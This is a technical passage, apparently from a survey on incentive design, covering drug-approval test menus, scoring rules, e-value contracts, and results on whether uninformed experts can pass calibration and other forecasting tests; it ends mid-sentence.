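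### Does the regulator know the cost and the reward?

The limit is only as accurate as the estimates of C and R. For a $10 billion drug under the two-trial rule, the limit is 31% with the lowest estimate of Phase III costs that Bates and colleagues cite ($20 million) and 2.1% with the highest ($291 million).

The value of approval is even harder to estimate, because it depends on future sales, which the company can predict better than the regulator. The regulator can protect itself by assuming a low cost and a high reward. But if the actual reward is a tenth of the assumed one, the test will be ten times as strict as the limit requires. Hossain and colleagues warn that overly strict tests do the most harm to effective drugs with low revenue, such as cheap medicines and treatments for rare diseases.

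### Can companies manipulate the data?

All these results assume that a useless drug passes no more often than the test level allows. Suppose a company in the running example measures two independent outcomes and reports the better one. A useless drug then passes 9.75% of the time instead of 5%, and the limit on useless approvals rises from 50% to 97.5%. With three outcomes, a useless drug passes 14.3% of the time and earns an average profit of $4.3 million, so every company enters.

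Hossain and colleagues argue that fabricating results carries serious legal and reputational risks. Paying for each new trial deters repeated attempts, but choosing among outcomes that the company has already measured costs almost nothing. To prevent such selection, the regulator can require the company to name the outcome that counts before the trial begins, and ignore the others when it decides on approval.

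## Can a menu of tests bring out the agent's exact belief?

A regulator can learn more than a yes or a no if it offers several tests on different terms and sees which one the company picks. But adding options is not enough to reveal the company's exact belief. Two companies with the same costs and markets would choose the same test from Bates and colleagues' largest menu, even if one gives its drug a 20% chance of working and the other gives its drug an 80% chance.

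To bring out beliefs, the regulator has to leave some options off the menu and charge for the rest. Shi and colleagues work out exactly which menus succeed. Each contract combines a test threshold, a reward for passing and a fee that the company pays before the trial. They call a menu *separating* if every company expects to earn strictly more from the contract intended for its belief than from any other, and does not expect to lose money on it.

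### A looser test for likelier drugs

Suppose the regulator wants at most 25% of the drugs it approves to be useless. It can reach that target with a looser test when a drug is likely to work, because fewer of the drugs that pass will then have passed by luck. If a company's belief is w, the share of useless drugs among its approvals is

(1 − w) × level / [(1 − w) × level + w × power].

The regulator wants the loosest test that keeps this share within the cap, since a looser test also approves more working drugs. Rearranging gives the condition

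power / level ≥ (1 − w)/w × (1 − cap)/cap.

With a cap of 25%, the last factor is 3. A drug with a 20% chance of working therefore needs a test that working drugs pass 12 times as often as useless ones, while a drug with a 50% chance needs one that they pass 3 times as often.

To turn these ratios into thresholds, suppose that trial results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for a useless drug and on 1 for a working drug. Stricter tests then have a higher ratio of power to level. A ratio of 12 requires a level of 0.44%, which gives a power of 5.2%. A ratio of 3 requires a level of 17.6%, which gives a power of 53%.

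Separate thresholds let many more working drugs pass. Suppose 1,000 drugs each have a 20% chance of working and another 1,000 each have a 50% chance, so that 700 of the 2,000 work. If the regulator has to use one test for all of them, capping useless drugs at 25% of approvals requires a significance level of about 4.2%, and 163 working drugs pass. With a separate test for each group, 274 working drugs pass, and useless drugs still make up 25% of approvals.

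A regulator that counted a wrong approval and a wrong rejection as equally bad would instead set thresholds of about 3% and 31% for the two groups. The results of Shi and colleagues apply to any rule for setting thresholds, as long as a more confident company never faces a stricter test.

The regulator can't just ask for w and apply the rule, because every company would prefer the looser test. A company that claimed a 75% chance would not need a test, since a group in which 75% of the drugs work already satisfies the cap.

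### Every separating menu comes from a convex curve

A company with belief w that picks a contract expects

reward × [level + w × (power − level)] − fee.

For each contract this is a straight line in w, with slope reward × (power − level). As under a scoring rule, the company picks the contract whose line is highest at its belief, so the value function V(w) is the height of the highest line at each w.

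The theorem of Shi and colleagues, restated in terms of w, is that a menu is separating exactly when there is a strictly convex, increasing function V, not negative at the lowest belief the regulator wants to serve, such that the contract for belief w has

reward = V′(w) / (power − level)

fee = reward × [level + w × (power − level)] − V(w).

To prove that such a menu works, take the contract for some belief r. Its line has slope V′(r) by the first formula and height V(r) at r by the second, so it is the supporting line of V at r. As with a scoring rule, each company then does strictly best with the contract for its own belief because V is strictly convex. The company also makes no loss, because V is increasing and starts at zero or above.

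For the other direction, let V(w) be the expected payoff of a company with belief w from its own contract in an arbitrary separating menu. Each contract's line touches V at one belief and lies below it at all others, so V is strictly convex and the two formulas follow. The slopes are positive because a working drug passes more often than a useless one.

The argument hardly depends on the contracts involving tests. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, prove a single theorem for every setting in which an agent's expected payoff from each report is a straight-line function of its private information. Its special cases include the characterisation of proper scoring rules and Roger Myerson's 1981 result on sales to a buyer who privately knows what a good is worth.

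The test still has to pass working drugs at least slightly more often than useless ones, because the reward formula divides by the difference, power − level. Under the 25% cap, this limits the menu to beliefs below 75%. Above that, the threshold rule approves every drug, so the difference is zero and no reward for passing can distinguish a company whose belief is 80% from one whose belief is 90%.

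### A worked menu

Take V(w) = 10w², in millions of dollars, so V′(w) = 20w. The table gives the contracts for three beliefs, with the same bell-curve trial and 25% cap.

| Belief w | Level | Power | Reward | Fee | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.44% | 5.2% | $83 million | $0.76 million | $0.4 million |
| 0.5 | 17.6% | 53% | $28.5 million | $7.5 million | $2.5 million |
| 0.7 | 74% | 95% | $66 million | $54 million | $4.9 million |

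For w = 0.5, the slope V′ is 10 and the gap between the test's power and level is 0.351, so the reward for passing is 10/0.351, or about $28.5 million. The company passes 35.1% of the time, so it collects $10 million on average. After paying the $7.5 million fee, it keeps V(0.5) = $2.5 million on average.

If the company with a belief of 0.2 takes the contract for 0.5, its chance of passing rises from 1.4% to 24.6%. At that contract's lower reward, this chance is worth $7 million. But the fee is $7.5 million, so the company expects to lose $0.5 million instead of gaining $0.4 million. If the company with a belief of 0.5 takes the strict contract, it pays only $0.76 million but passes just 2.8% of the time. Its expected profit is then $1.6 million instead of $2.5 million. Switching lowers each company's expected profit by $0.9 million.

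The fee rises steadily with the belief, but the reward falls and then rises again. At w = 0.2 a working drug is only five percentage points more likely to pass than a useless one, so the reward has to be large for the company's belief to matter to its payoff. At w = 0.7 the gap is 21 points, down from 35 at w = 0.5, and V is also steeper, so the reward rises again. The contract for 0.7 is much like a $54 million deposit that the company gets back with a bonus if it passes an easy test.

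### A scoring rule on a hidden state

We can also work out what each contract pays on average if the drug works and if it doesn't. For the contract for belief r, these averages are

reward × power − fee = 20r − 10r² if the drug works

reward × level − fee = −10r² if it does not.

This is the quadratic rule in its ticket form. The company in effect buys 20r tickets, at prices rising evenly from zero, that each pay $1 million if the drug works. Claiming r when it believes w lowers its expected payoff by $10(r − w)² million. Shi and colleagues show that, in every separating menu, the average payoffs in the two states form a strictly proper scoring rule for the probability that the drug works.

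The regulator can do this without finding out whether the drug works, because it knows how likely working and useless drugs are to pass each test. A working drug passes the test for w = 0.5 about 35 percentage points more often than a useless one. A reward of $28.5 million for passing therefore makes the company $10 million better off on average if its drug works than if it doesn't, the same difference as under a scoring rule that pays based on whether the drug works. If the test is less informative, the regulator has to pay more for a pass to create the same difference.

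The company receives these amounts only on average, so the result depends heavily on the company being risk neutral. Under a direct scoring rule, a company that reported 0.2 would gain $3.6 million if its drug worked and lose $0.4 million if it did not. Under the menu, it would have a 1.4% chance of gaining about $83 million and would otherwise lose $0.76 million. A cautious company might reject the menu even though it would accept the scoring rule.

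The regulator also has to know the power of each test. Shi and colleagues examine a menu that assumes an effect size of 1. They find that the share of useless approvals can exceed the cap if the actual effect is smaller than 1, while a larger effect does almost no harm. They recommend designing the menu for the smallest plausible effect.

### A short menu

A menu with a separate contract for every possible belief would be infinitely long. Suppose the regulator offers only the contracts for beliefs of 20% and 50%. A company with belief w expects a payoff of 4w − 0.4 from the first and 10w − 2.5 from the second, and the two are equal at w = 35%. Companies with beliefs below 10% stay out, those between 10% and 35% take the strict test, and those above 35% take the loose one. The regulator therefore learns only which of these three ranges a company's belief is in.

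This is harmless if every company's belief is either 20% or 50%. Otherwise, the short menu lets some companies exceed the cap. A company with a belief just above 35% would take the test meant for 50%, and 38% of its approvals would be useless. If a company with a belief of 10% takes the strict test, 43% of its approvals would be useless.

The regulator can fix this by setting each test for the least confident company that would choose it. In this example, it would tighten the levels to about 0.02% and 4.2% and reset the rewards and fees so that the two lines stay the same. The companies would then make the same choices as before, and no group would exceed the cap. But the more confident companies in each range would face a stricter test than their beliefs justify.

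Shi and colleagues give a method for building menus when there are only a few possible beliefs. It starts with the contract for the least confident company and adds one contract at a time. At each step the regulator only has to check that companies with neighbouring beliefs don't want to swap contracts, because this also rules out swaps between companies whose beliefs are further apart. The regulator can set each new contract's fee anywhere within a range, and changing the fee changes the belief at which companies switch contracts.

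### What the regulator gives up

If the regulator knew each company's belief, it could raise the fees until no company expected any profit. In the worked menu, it could charge $1.16 million instead of $0.76 million for the strict test, and $10 million instead of $7.5 million for the test at 17.6%. Because beliefs are private, confident companies keep some expected profit. The average of V(w) over all companies is the *information rent*. If beliefs of 0.2 and 0.5 are equally common, this rent is $1.45 million per company.

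The rent would be larger if the fees had to cover a $10 million trial. The regulator could multiply every amount in the menu by 13 to bring the fee for the strict contract to $10 million. This would raise the reward for passing the strict test to $1.1 billion, and the company with a belief of 0.5 would keep about $33 million.

If the regulator offered everyone the strict contract meant for the least confident company, more confident companies would still get some of the surplus because they are more likely to pass. The *screening cost* is only the extra surplus that companies get when the regulator offers the menu instead. In the worked menu, it is zero for the company at 0.2 and $0.9 million for the company at 0.5.

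Shi and colleagues prove that the regulator can make the screening cost as small as it likes. The method is to choose a V that lies just above the line of the single contract and curves only slightly. Suppose the regulator charges the full $1.16 million for the strict test, so that the company at 0.2 breaks even. It can then choose

V(w) = 4(w − 0.2) + 0.1(w − 0.2)².

The first term is what every company would expect from the strict contract alone. The second is the screening cost, which for the company at 0.5 is 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.009, or $9,000.

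| Contract | Level | Reward | Fee | Company at 0.2 expects | Company at 0.5 expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.44% | $83 million | $1.16 million | $0 | $1,200,000 |
| Loose | 17.6% | $11.6 million | $2.85 million | −$9,000 | $1,209,000 |

The confident company gets a much easier test in exchange for a higher fee and a smaller reward. Its expected profit barely changes, but a working drug now has a 53% chance of approval instead of 5%. Shi and colleagues point out that the regulator also wants working drugs approved, so both sides gain. Menus in other settings often involve a sacrifice. In *Contracting for Information* (2026), for example, a principal offers a menu of experiments to researchers with different private costs, and the high-cost researcher gathers at most the ideal amount of information.

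Shi and colleagues describe this kind of elicitation as essentially free, but a low screening cost also means a weak incentive, because a confident company's gain from choosing its own contract over the single contract equals the screening cost. In the table, each company prefers the right contract by only $9,000, when the rewards are in the millions. A small mistake about the power of the test, a slight dislike of risk or a minor administrative burden could outweigh that. A regulator that wanted a safety margin would have to accept a higher screening cost.

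The information rent remains even when the screening cost is gone. The company at 0.5 still keeps $1.2 million, because it could earn that much from the strict contract.

### When the market sets the reward

A drug regulator does not choose what approval is worth. If every approved drug for a disease earns about $100 million, the regulator can vary only the threshold and the fee. The first formula of the theorem then works in reverse. The reward R and the thresholds are fixed, so they determine the slope of the value function:

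V′(w) = R × (power − level).

V is zero at the lowest belief the regulator wants to serve. Adding up these slopes from there gives V at every other belief, which leaves exactly one separating menu. The table shows part of that menu for a reward of $100 million and a lowest belief of 0.2.

| Belief w | Level | Fee | Expected payoff | Payoff from the strictest contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.44% | $1.4 million | $0 | $0 |
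| 0.35 | 4.2% | $9.1 million | $1.7 million | $0.7 million |
| 0.5 | 17.6% | $29.3 million | $5.8 million | $1.4 million |

The fee for the loose test is unique only because the menu has to work for all the beliefs between 0.2 and 0.5. If every company's belief were either 0.2 or 0.5, any fee between $24.6 million and $33.7 million would separate the two groups.

The screening cost for the company at 0.5 is now $4.4 million, and the regulator can't reduce it by choosing a flatter V. But the market pays the reward, so the regulator doesn't have to provide this money. The regulator collects $29.3 million from the confident company instead of $1.4 million. Shi and colleagues suggest that the Food and Drug Administration could charge for looser tests through a down payment or extra trial requirements. A down payment seems better, since extra requirements would use up money that a payment would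 transfer.

The cost of the trial sets a lower limit on the fee. In the running example, the trial costs $10 million, but a company with a belief of 0.2 would pay at most $1.4 million for the strictest test. Without a subsidy, a menu with these thresholds could serve only companies with beliefs above about 0.34.

With a fixed reward, a menu of tests also can't bring out the exact beliefs of the most confident companies. V has to be convex, so the gap between power and level has to keep growing as the test gets looser. But with an effect size of 1, the gap grows only until the level reaches 31%. Loosening the test from 31% to 41% raises a useless drug's chance of passing by ten points and a working drug's by about nine. A doubtful company would therefore pay more for the change than a confident one, so any fee that attracted the confident company would also attract the doubtful one.

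| Effect size | Loosest level on the menu | Beliefs w the menu can elicit | Null probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | Up to 67% | From 0.33 |
| 1 | 31% | Up to 57% | From 0.43 |
| 2 | 16% | Up to 36% | From 0.64 |

A more informative trial elicits a narrower range of beliefs. When working drugs do much better than useless ones, most of them pass even a strict test, and loosening it mainly lets more useless ones through. The 25% cap would still allow a looser test for confident companies, but the regulator can't offer one without also attracting less confident ones. Shi and colleagues also find that a more powerful test leaves companies with a larger rent, because it increases the slope of V.

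If the menu fixed the fee instead of the reward, it usually couldn't separate confident companies from doubtful ones. To attract only the confident ones, the loose contract would have to pay more on average than the strict one for a working drug and less for a useless drug. With equal fees, this requires the loose test to have a higher ratio of power to level than the strict test. For ordinary tests the loose test's ratio is lower, as in the worked menu, where it is 3 for the loose test and 12 for the strict one.

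### Eliciting the size of an effect

The menus described so far elicit the probability that a drug works, assuming that all working drugs are equally effective. A company may instead know roughly how effective its drug is but not how much patients' results will vary. The likelihood-ratio contract fails in this case because the company can profit by exaggerating the effect or understating the variation. Ramdas designs menus of e-values for this case.

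The replacement rewards a company for a result close to its claim. Suppose the trial produces an estimate x, which follows a bell curve around the true effect μ with an unknown standard deviation σ. The company claims an effect m before the trial and receives the cost of the trial multiplied by

1 + η × [exp(−(x − m)²/2a) − exp(−x²/2a)],

where the principal chooses the width a and a number η between 0 and 1. The first exponential is a bonus that is largest when the result equals the claim. The second is a deduction that is largest when the result is zero.

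Averaging over the noise lowers and widens both curves but leaves their centres at m and zero. So the average bonus is largest when m = μ, whatever the noise, and the deduction does not depend on the claim. If the true effect is zero or negative, it is closer to zero than to any positive claim, so on average the deduction exceeds the bonus and the company loses money. The table shows the average profit from a $10 million trial when the drug's true effect is 1, a = 1 and η = 0.9.

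| Claimed effect | Profit if σ = 1 | Profit if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1.0 million | $0.3 million |
| 1 (true) | $1.4 million | $0.4 million |
| 2 | $0 | $0 |
| 3 | −$2.6 million | −$0.9 million |

The reward always stays between $1 million and $19 million, which is a poor prize for a very convincing trial. Ramdas therefore also shows how to add a second payment that grows with the evidence and does not depend on the claim. One version depends on the number of positive results, and multiplies the stake by 186 if all ten results in a trial are positive.

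Ramdas requires each contract to be *admissible*, which means that the principal could not raise its payment for some results, without lowering it for others, and still deter every useless product. This sounds like a harmless demand for generosity, but it can conflict with honesty. Suppose results can't be negative, and a product is useless if its average result is 1 or less. Nothing else is known about how the results vary. With a single observation x, Ramdas proves that every admissible contract pays the cost of the trial multiplied by

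1 + λ(x − 1), for some λ between 0 and 1.

The average is 1 + λ(μ − 1), so every company with a mean above 1 wants the largest λ on offer. A company with a mean of 1.1 picks the same contract as one with a mean of 10, so the principal can't tell them apart.

Two independent observations x and y are enough, because the average of their product is μ². Ramdas combines the average of the two results with their product, giving the product more weight when the claim m is higher. The average profit, as a multiple of the trial's cost, is

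η(μ − 1) × [1 + (m + 1)(μ + 1)] / √(1 + (m + 1)²),

where η is now below about 0.71. This is the spherical rule again. The claim determines the direction of an arrow, (1, m + 1), and the profit is largest when it points the same way as (1, μ + 1). The company doesn't need to know anything about its results except their mean.

The incentive to be honest is weak, however. With η = 0.7 and a $10 million trial, a company with a true mean of 2 expects a profit of $22.1 million if it is honest, $21.9 million if it claims 5 and $21.5 million if it claims 10. Exaggerating fivefold lowers its expected profit by less than 3%.

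A principal who gives up admissibility needs only one observation to elicit the exact belief. For a claimed mean m and an observation x, Ramdas's example pays the cost of the trial multiplied by (1 + mx)/√(2(1 + m²)). A company with a mean of 1 that claims a mean of 2 gets back 95% of its cost on average, so the principal could add 5% of the cost to every payment under that contract without making useless products profitable. Under the contract for a claim of 5, the principal could add 17%. But if the principal made both additions, a company with a true mean of 2 would do better by claiming 5. The simpler contract may be good enough for a principal who cares more about honest claims than about paying as much as possible while still deterring useless products.

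No number of observations helps if results can be arbitrarily bad. A treatment might help almost everyone but very rarely do so much harm that its average effect is negative. A trial of fixed size would probably miss the harm, so a contract that deterred every agent with such a treatment could not guarantee a profit to any agent with a good one. The principal needs to know a lower limit for the results, or something about the shape of their distribution.

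Ramdas assumes that companies are risk-neutral and make their claims before a trial of fixed size. The contracts of Chugg and colleagues let companies stop a trial at any time without making useless drugs profitable. It is an open question whether a company would still claim its true effect if it could also choose when to stop, because the best claim for a trial that might end early may differ from the best claim for one that runs its full length.

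## Can someone who knows nothing still get paid?

Under the $100 quadratic rule, an agent who knows nothing about an event can report 50% and collect $75 regardless of the outcome. If everyone knows that the event has a 10% chance, the agent can repeat that figure and collect $91 on average. A perfect forecaster would get only $100, so the principal spends most of her money on information she already had.

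### Paying only for improvement

The principal can fix this by paying the difference between the agent's score and the score of her own forecast. If her forecast is 30%, the agent receives

$100 × [(0.3 − x)² − (r − x)²],

where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The report has no effect on the first term, so honesty remains optimal. An agent who repeats the principal's 30% gets nothing. An agent who also believes 30% but reports something else expects to lose money. An agent with a belief of 80% expects to earn $25.

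That last agent gains $45 if the event happens but has to pay the principal $55 if it doesn't, which conflicts with limited liability. To keep every payment from going negative, the principal would have to add at least $51 when the event happens and $91 when it doesn't. But adding those amounts restores the original quadratic rule.

The principal also needs a good forecast of her own. If she uses 30% when everyone in the business knows the chance is 50%, anyone can earn $4 on average by telling her so.

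### Can a contract attract only informed experts?

Ideally, an informed expert would accept the principal's contract and an uninformed one would turn it down. Olszewski and Sandroni (2007), in *Contracts and uncertainty*, prove that no contract can achieve this if it must be profitable for an informed expert whatever the probability is. Their uninformed expert does not know the probability and is extremely cautious, accepting a contract only if it is profitable on average in the worst case. Even this expert accepts every contract that an informed expert would accept whatever the probability is.

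An uninformed expert can still expect to gain by choosing the report at random. In one example, an expert who reports 100% gains $1.10 if the event happens and loses $0.40 if it doesn't, and an expert who reports 0% faces the reverse. If an uninformed expert settles on either report, the true odds may make a $0.40 loss certain. But an expert who flips a coin between the two reports expects to gain $0.35 whether or not the event happens.

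The general proof treats the contract as a game against Nature, an imaginary opponent who chooses the probability of the event. Whatever probability Nature chooses, an expert who knew it could make a profitable report. The *minimax theorem* then guarantees that a single random strategy is profitable against every choice Nature could make, so the uninformed expert can use it.

This result also holds when the principal pays for improvement on her own forecast. Suppose she already believes the probability is 30%. An expert who knows that it is exactly 30% earns nothing. If the principal adds $1 to attract that expert, an uninformed expert can also report 30% and collect the dollar.

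Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues (2011), in *Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued*, respond that the principal has no reason to attract an expert who can't improve her decisions. They prove that she can screen out uninformed experts if an informed expert's probabilities come from a restricted set that meets certain conditions related to convexity (a set of probabilities is convex if it has no gaps). They also argue that when these conditions fail, an informed expert may not be valuable to her.

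For example, suppose an informed expert always puts the probability of an event at either at most 10% or at least 50%. The principal, whose own forecast is 30%, can pay the expert for improving on it and charge a $2 entry fee. An informed expert expects to gain at least $4 before the fee, and so at least $2 after it. An expert who knows only what the principal knows expects to lose at least $2, so she stays out. This works because an informed expert's forecast is never close to 30%. If it could be 30%, the principal would have to make the contract attractive to an informed expert with that forecast, and an uninformed expert could pretend to be her.

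### Passing a calibration test without any knowledge

A natural way to try to catch an uninformed expert is to test a long record of their forecasts for *calibration*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain, about 20% of the days for which they forecast 20%, and so on.

A cruder test only compares the average forecast with the overall share of rainy days. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows how to pass it without knowing anything about the weather. The forecaster says 50% on the first day. After that, they say 100% if their forecasts so far have been too low on average and 0% if they have been too high. The sum of the forecasts then stays within half a day of the number of rainy days. After 100 days, the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the actual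 share of rainy days, whatever the weather.

Calibration is harder to fake because the forecasts have to be right within each group of days. A forecaster who follows a fixed rule will always be badly wrong if it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. But *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a forecaster who randomises can get as close to perfect calibration as they like for any sequence of weather. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) reports that several journals rejected the paper because they thought the result could not be true, and that it took seven years to be published.

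Hart gives a short proof that again uses the minimax theorem. Nature may use any strategy, including one that reacts to past forecasts, but can't see the forecaster's random choice for the day in advance. If the forecaster knew Nature's strategy, they could work out each day's chance of rain and announce it, rounded to the nearest 10%. On days when they forecast 70%, the true chance would be between 65% and 75%, so over many such days it would rain between about 60% and 80% of the time. The forecaster therefore has a well-calibrated reply to every strategy.

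The minimax theorem turns this into one random strategy that is well calibrated against all of them. Logic alone does not justify that step. As Hart points out, every child has a mother, but nobody is the mother of all children. The step is valid here because the forecaster can randomise and the game has a finite number of days and possible forecasts.

By this argument, N³ days are enough to reduce the expected calibration error to 1/N. An uninformed forecaster can therefore get within 10 percentage points in 1,000 days, but getting within one point could take a million days, about 2,700 years. The proof shows only that a strategy achieving this exists, but other researchers have since constructed specific ones.

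Calibration is also a weak standard of expertise. Suppose it rains every other day. One forecaster always says 50%, and another correctly alternates between 100% and 0%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but under the $100 quadratic rule the first earns $75 a day and the second earns $100. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) describes the standard way to split the average squared error into a calibration error and a *refinement* score, which reflects expertise because it measures how well the forecasts sort rainy days from dry ones. An uninformed forecaster can bring the calibration error close to zero, and the paper proves that this holds under every proper rule with bounded payments.

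However, a forecaster can get refinement by using someone else's forecasts. Whenever an expert says 70%, an imitator can look up how often it rained on earlier days when the expert said 70%, and forecast that share. In the long run, the imitator's squared error is no larger than the expert's refinement score, so the imitator does at least as well as the expert, and better if the expert is badly calibrated. A principal who pays for accuracy therefore has to keep the expert's forecasts private until everyone else has reported.

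### Would a better test work?

The weakness is not special to calibration. Alvaro Sandroni and others extended the result to large classes of tests in the early 2000s, and Olszewski and Sandroni later gave a very general version. It covers every test that meets two conditions:

- An expert who knows the true probabilities is likely to pass.
- The verdict at any time depends only on the forecasts and outcomes up to then.

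If a true expert has a 95% chance of passing such a test, an uninformed forecaster who knows the test can get as close to that chance as they like, whatever the data turn out to be. The proof uses another game against Nature, in which the forecaster wins by passing the test. A forecaster who knew Nature's strategy could pass with a 95% chance by reporting the true probabilities. This implies that a single random strategy does almost as well against every strategy Nature could use.

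Penalties do not help either. Suppose the principal pays the expert in advance and fines them $100,000 if their forecasts later fail a test that an informed expert fails 5% of the time. An informed expert needs at least $5,000 to accept. An uninformed expert can keep the chance of failing barely above 5%, so any payment above $5,000 attracts them too. Doubling the fine doubles the payment both need.

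These results assume that the forecaster knows which test the principal will use, or at least the odds that she will choose each one. Keeping this secret would help the principal, because no strategy can pass every reasonable test. Olszewski and Sandroni show that for any random strategy, there is a test and a sequence of data on which the forecaster almost certainly fails, even though a true expert would pass that test at least half the time. But a principal who tests many forecasters may find it hard to keep her methods secret.

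### Tests that an uninformed forecaster can fail

The principal can do better if the expert hands over a complete theory at the start. The theory must give the chance of rain after every possible history, such as the chance on Wednesday if it rains on Monday but not on Tuesday. The principal can then reject the expert partly because of predictions about situations that have not arisen.

Dekel and Feinberg (2005), in *A Category Test that Cannot be Manipulated*, construct a test of this kind. For each theory, they choose a set of weather sequences that is small in a topological sense but has probability 1 if the theory is true. The expert passes if the actual weather belongs to the set. No matter how an uninformed expert randomises, they are certain to fail on many sequences. The proof relies on the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the usual axioms of mathematics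 neither prove nor disprove. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, prove the same kind of result without that assumption.

These tests show what is possible in principle, but they would be hard to use. Few experts could write down a theory of every possible future, and an uninformed expert fails only if the actual weather happens to be one of the bad sequences.

If the expert gives only daily forecasts, the exceptions are even more abstract. Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, proves that an uninformed forecaster can pass any *Borel* test that a true expert always passes, even one that needs infinitely many days of data to reach a verdict. Borel is a technical condition that practically any test someone could write down would meet. Exceptions exist if one accepts the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians prove that an object exists without describing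 it.

The forecaster's strategy can also be impossible to carry out. *Any Inspection is Manipulable* shows that a forecaster can simultaneously pass every calibration test a computer could run, but only with a method that no computer could run. A principal might therefore exploit the limits of a forecaster's computing power, an idea Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra studied in 2006.

A more practical exception arises when the principal can rule out some theories in advance. Suppose she knows that the daily chance of rain is never between 40% and 60%. Olszewski and Sandroni's general result then no longer applies. Nature could choose at random between a 20% and an 80% chance, which makes rain 50% likely from the forecaster's point of view. A forecaster who is not allowed to say 50% may have no good reply, so the minimax argument fails. If the principal instead knows that the chance is always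 between 20% and 80%, the range of possible chances has no gap and an uninformed forecaster can still pass the test. A gap like the one between 40% and 60% also lets the principal charge an entry fee that only informed experts will pay.

### Comparing several experts

If a principal knows that one of two experts is informed, she can identify that expert with high probability by comparing their forecasts, as Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed in 2008. If both may be uninformed, they can each pass a comparative test by randomising independently.

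Barreras and Riascos (2016), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, use a contract that pays each of two experts their own quadratic score minus the other's, plus a small bonus. An informed expert who reports honestly expects at least the bonus, because the other expert can't expect a better score.

An uninformed expert has to worry that the other expert is informed. Suppose the uninformed expert thinks the chance of rain could be 20% or 80%. If the other expert knows which it is, the uninformed expert's safest report is 50%, which costs them $9 on average on the $100 scale. If the bonus is below $9, an uninformed expert who judges contracts by the worst case will turn this contract down.

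The contract works even if the principal observes only one outcome, but the experts must be unsure about each other. Two uninformed experts who agree to give the same forecast both collect the bonus. The principal also has to know something about the range of probabilities an uninformed expert considers possible, or she can't tell how small to make the bonus.

Comparison is harder when the principal sees the result of only one action. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies a decision-maker and an adviser who both have partial information. If the decision-maker rejects the adviser's advice, nobody sees what would have happened had they followed it. A decision-maker who wants to look well informed may also make worse decisions. Babichenko proves that, with two possible actions, no test that adds up scores can both identify the better-informed party and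 guarantee more than half the benefit of the best decisions.

### Making ignorance harmless

If the principal can't tell whether an expert is informed, she can still try to keep an uninformed one from doing damage. Echenique and Shmaya, in *You won't harm me if you fool me*, design a test that always passes a true theory. A false theory passes only if the principal would not do substantially worse by adopting it over her own. Since she judges harm by her original theory, people who start from different theories may disagree about which new ones to accept. In some versions of the test, a group of such people collectively rejects most theories, including true ones.

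Sandroni (2014), in *At Least Do No Harm*, achieves something similar by paying experts a fixed fee plus an amount equal to the improvement of their forecast over the principal's own. A review in the online legal journal Jotwell gives the example of a company that asks a tax expert how likely the authorities are to disallow a deduction. Suppose the company thinks the chance is 30%. An informed expert reports the true probability, because that maximizes the expected improvement.

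An uninformed expert who reports 50% could gain $24 on average if the authorities are certain to disallow the deduction, but could lose $16 if they are certain to allow it. Only a report of 30%, the company's own view, guarantees the full fee, so an expert who wants the best worst case will report that. The company then wastes the fee but doesn't receive bad advice.

This depends heavily on the expert being cautious. An uninformed expert with a strong but baseless hunch that the probability is 90% expects to do well by reporting 90%, so the contract gives them an incentive to try. Jotwell defends the worst-case assumption as reasonable for someone who has no idea of the probability, which seems right for a deliberate fraud but less so for an overconfident expert.

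Olszewski and Peski, in *The principal-agent approach to testing experts*, do not need to assume that the uninformed expert is cautious. Their principal makes a decision in every period and has a default action that she would take without advice. The expert chooses the length of a grace period during which the principal cannot dismiss them. After that, she dismisses them permanently as soon as the average benefit of their advice falls below their pay.

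Suppose the expert could earn $1,000 a month elsewhere. The principal pays $1,000 plus 1% of any gain she makes from the advice above $1,000. The 1% gives an informed expert a reason to report honestly, and the principal keeps almost all the surplus. If the expert is uninformed, either the advice happens to be worth its price or she eventually dismisses them. Losses during the grace period are finite, so they don't affect her average over an endless future.

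Real principals care about losses that come soon. Olszewski and Peski show that if both sides discount future payoffs at any fixed rate, no menu of contracts can come arbitrarily close to both goals. An expert who keeps only a small share of the gains also bears only a small share of the losses, and so has little incentive to avoid giving bad advice at the start. When both sides are very patient, suitable contracts exist if the principal can dismiss an expert and rehire them later, but generally not if dismissal must be permanent.

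### Why product trials are different

The minimax argument applies only if the agent has a profitable reply to everything Nature might do. A principal who wants to hire any informed forecaster has to offer a contract that meets this condition, because any pattern of weather might be the true one. A regulator doesn't want to attract useless drugs, so it can offer a contract that is unprofitable whenever the null hypothesis is true. The argument therefore doesn't show that a company with a useless drug can profit from a well-designed trial by randomising.

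The null is fixed before the trial, and the company's report doesn't affect how patients respond to the drug. A contract based on e-values can therefore ensure that no reward on the menu pays a company with a useless drug more than the trial's cost on average. Choosing a reward at random doesn't help the company, because an average of amounts that are all at or below the cost can't exceed it.

This protects against useless products, but a company that knows nothing about its drug can still make money. Suppose 20% of candidate drugs work and a company picks one at random. It believes the drug has a 20% chance of working, so it expects a $10 million profit from the trial in the running example. If only 5% of candidates worked, it would expect to lose $1.25 million and would stay out.

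The regulator may not mind paying companies that get lucky in this way, because the trial supplies the information they lack. When 20% of candidates work, 80% of the drugs that pass will work even if companies pick candidates at random. A regulator that wanted to keep uninformed companies out could use a separating menu, with fees set so that a company expects a profit only if it believes its drug has more than a 20% chance of working.

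## On the same case, which payment costs less and which reveals more?

In the running example, a regulator has three ways to use what the company knows. It can offer one test at the 5% level and see whether the company pays for the trial. It can offer the same test and also pay the company for a forecast r of whether its drug will pass. Or it can offer a menu of tests on different terms. The comparison below is a new calculation from published formulas and assumes that companies are risk-neutral.

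### What the regulator learns

If a company accepts the single test, the regulator learns only that its belief w is at least 6.7%. A scored forecast reveals the belief itself. An honest company reports r = 0.05 + 0.75w, so the regulator can calculate

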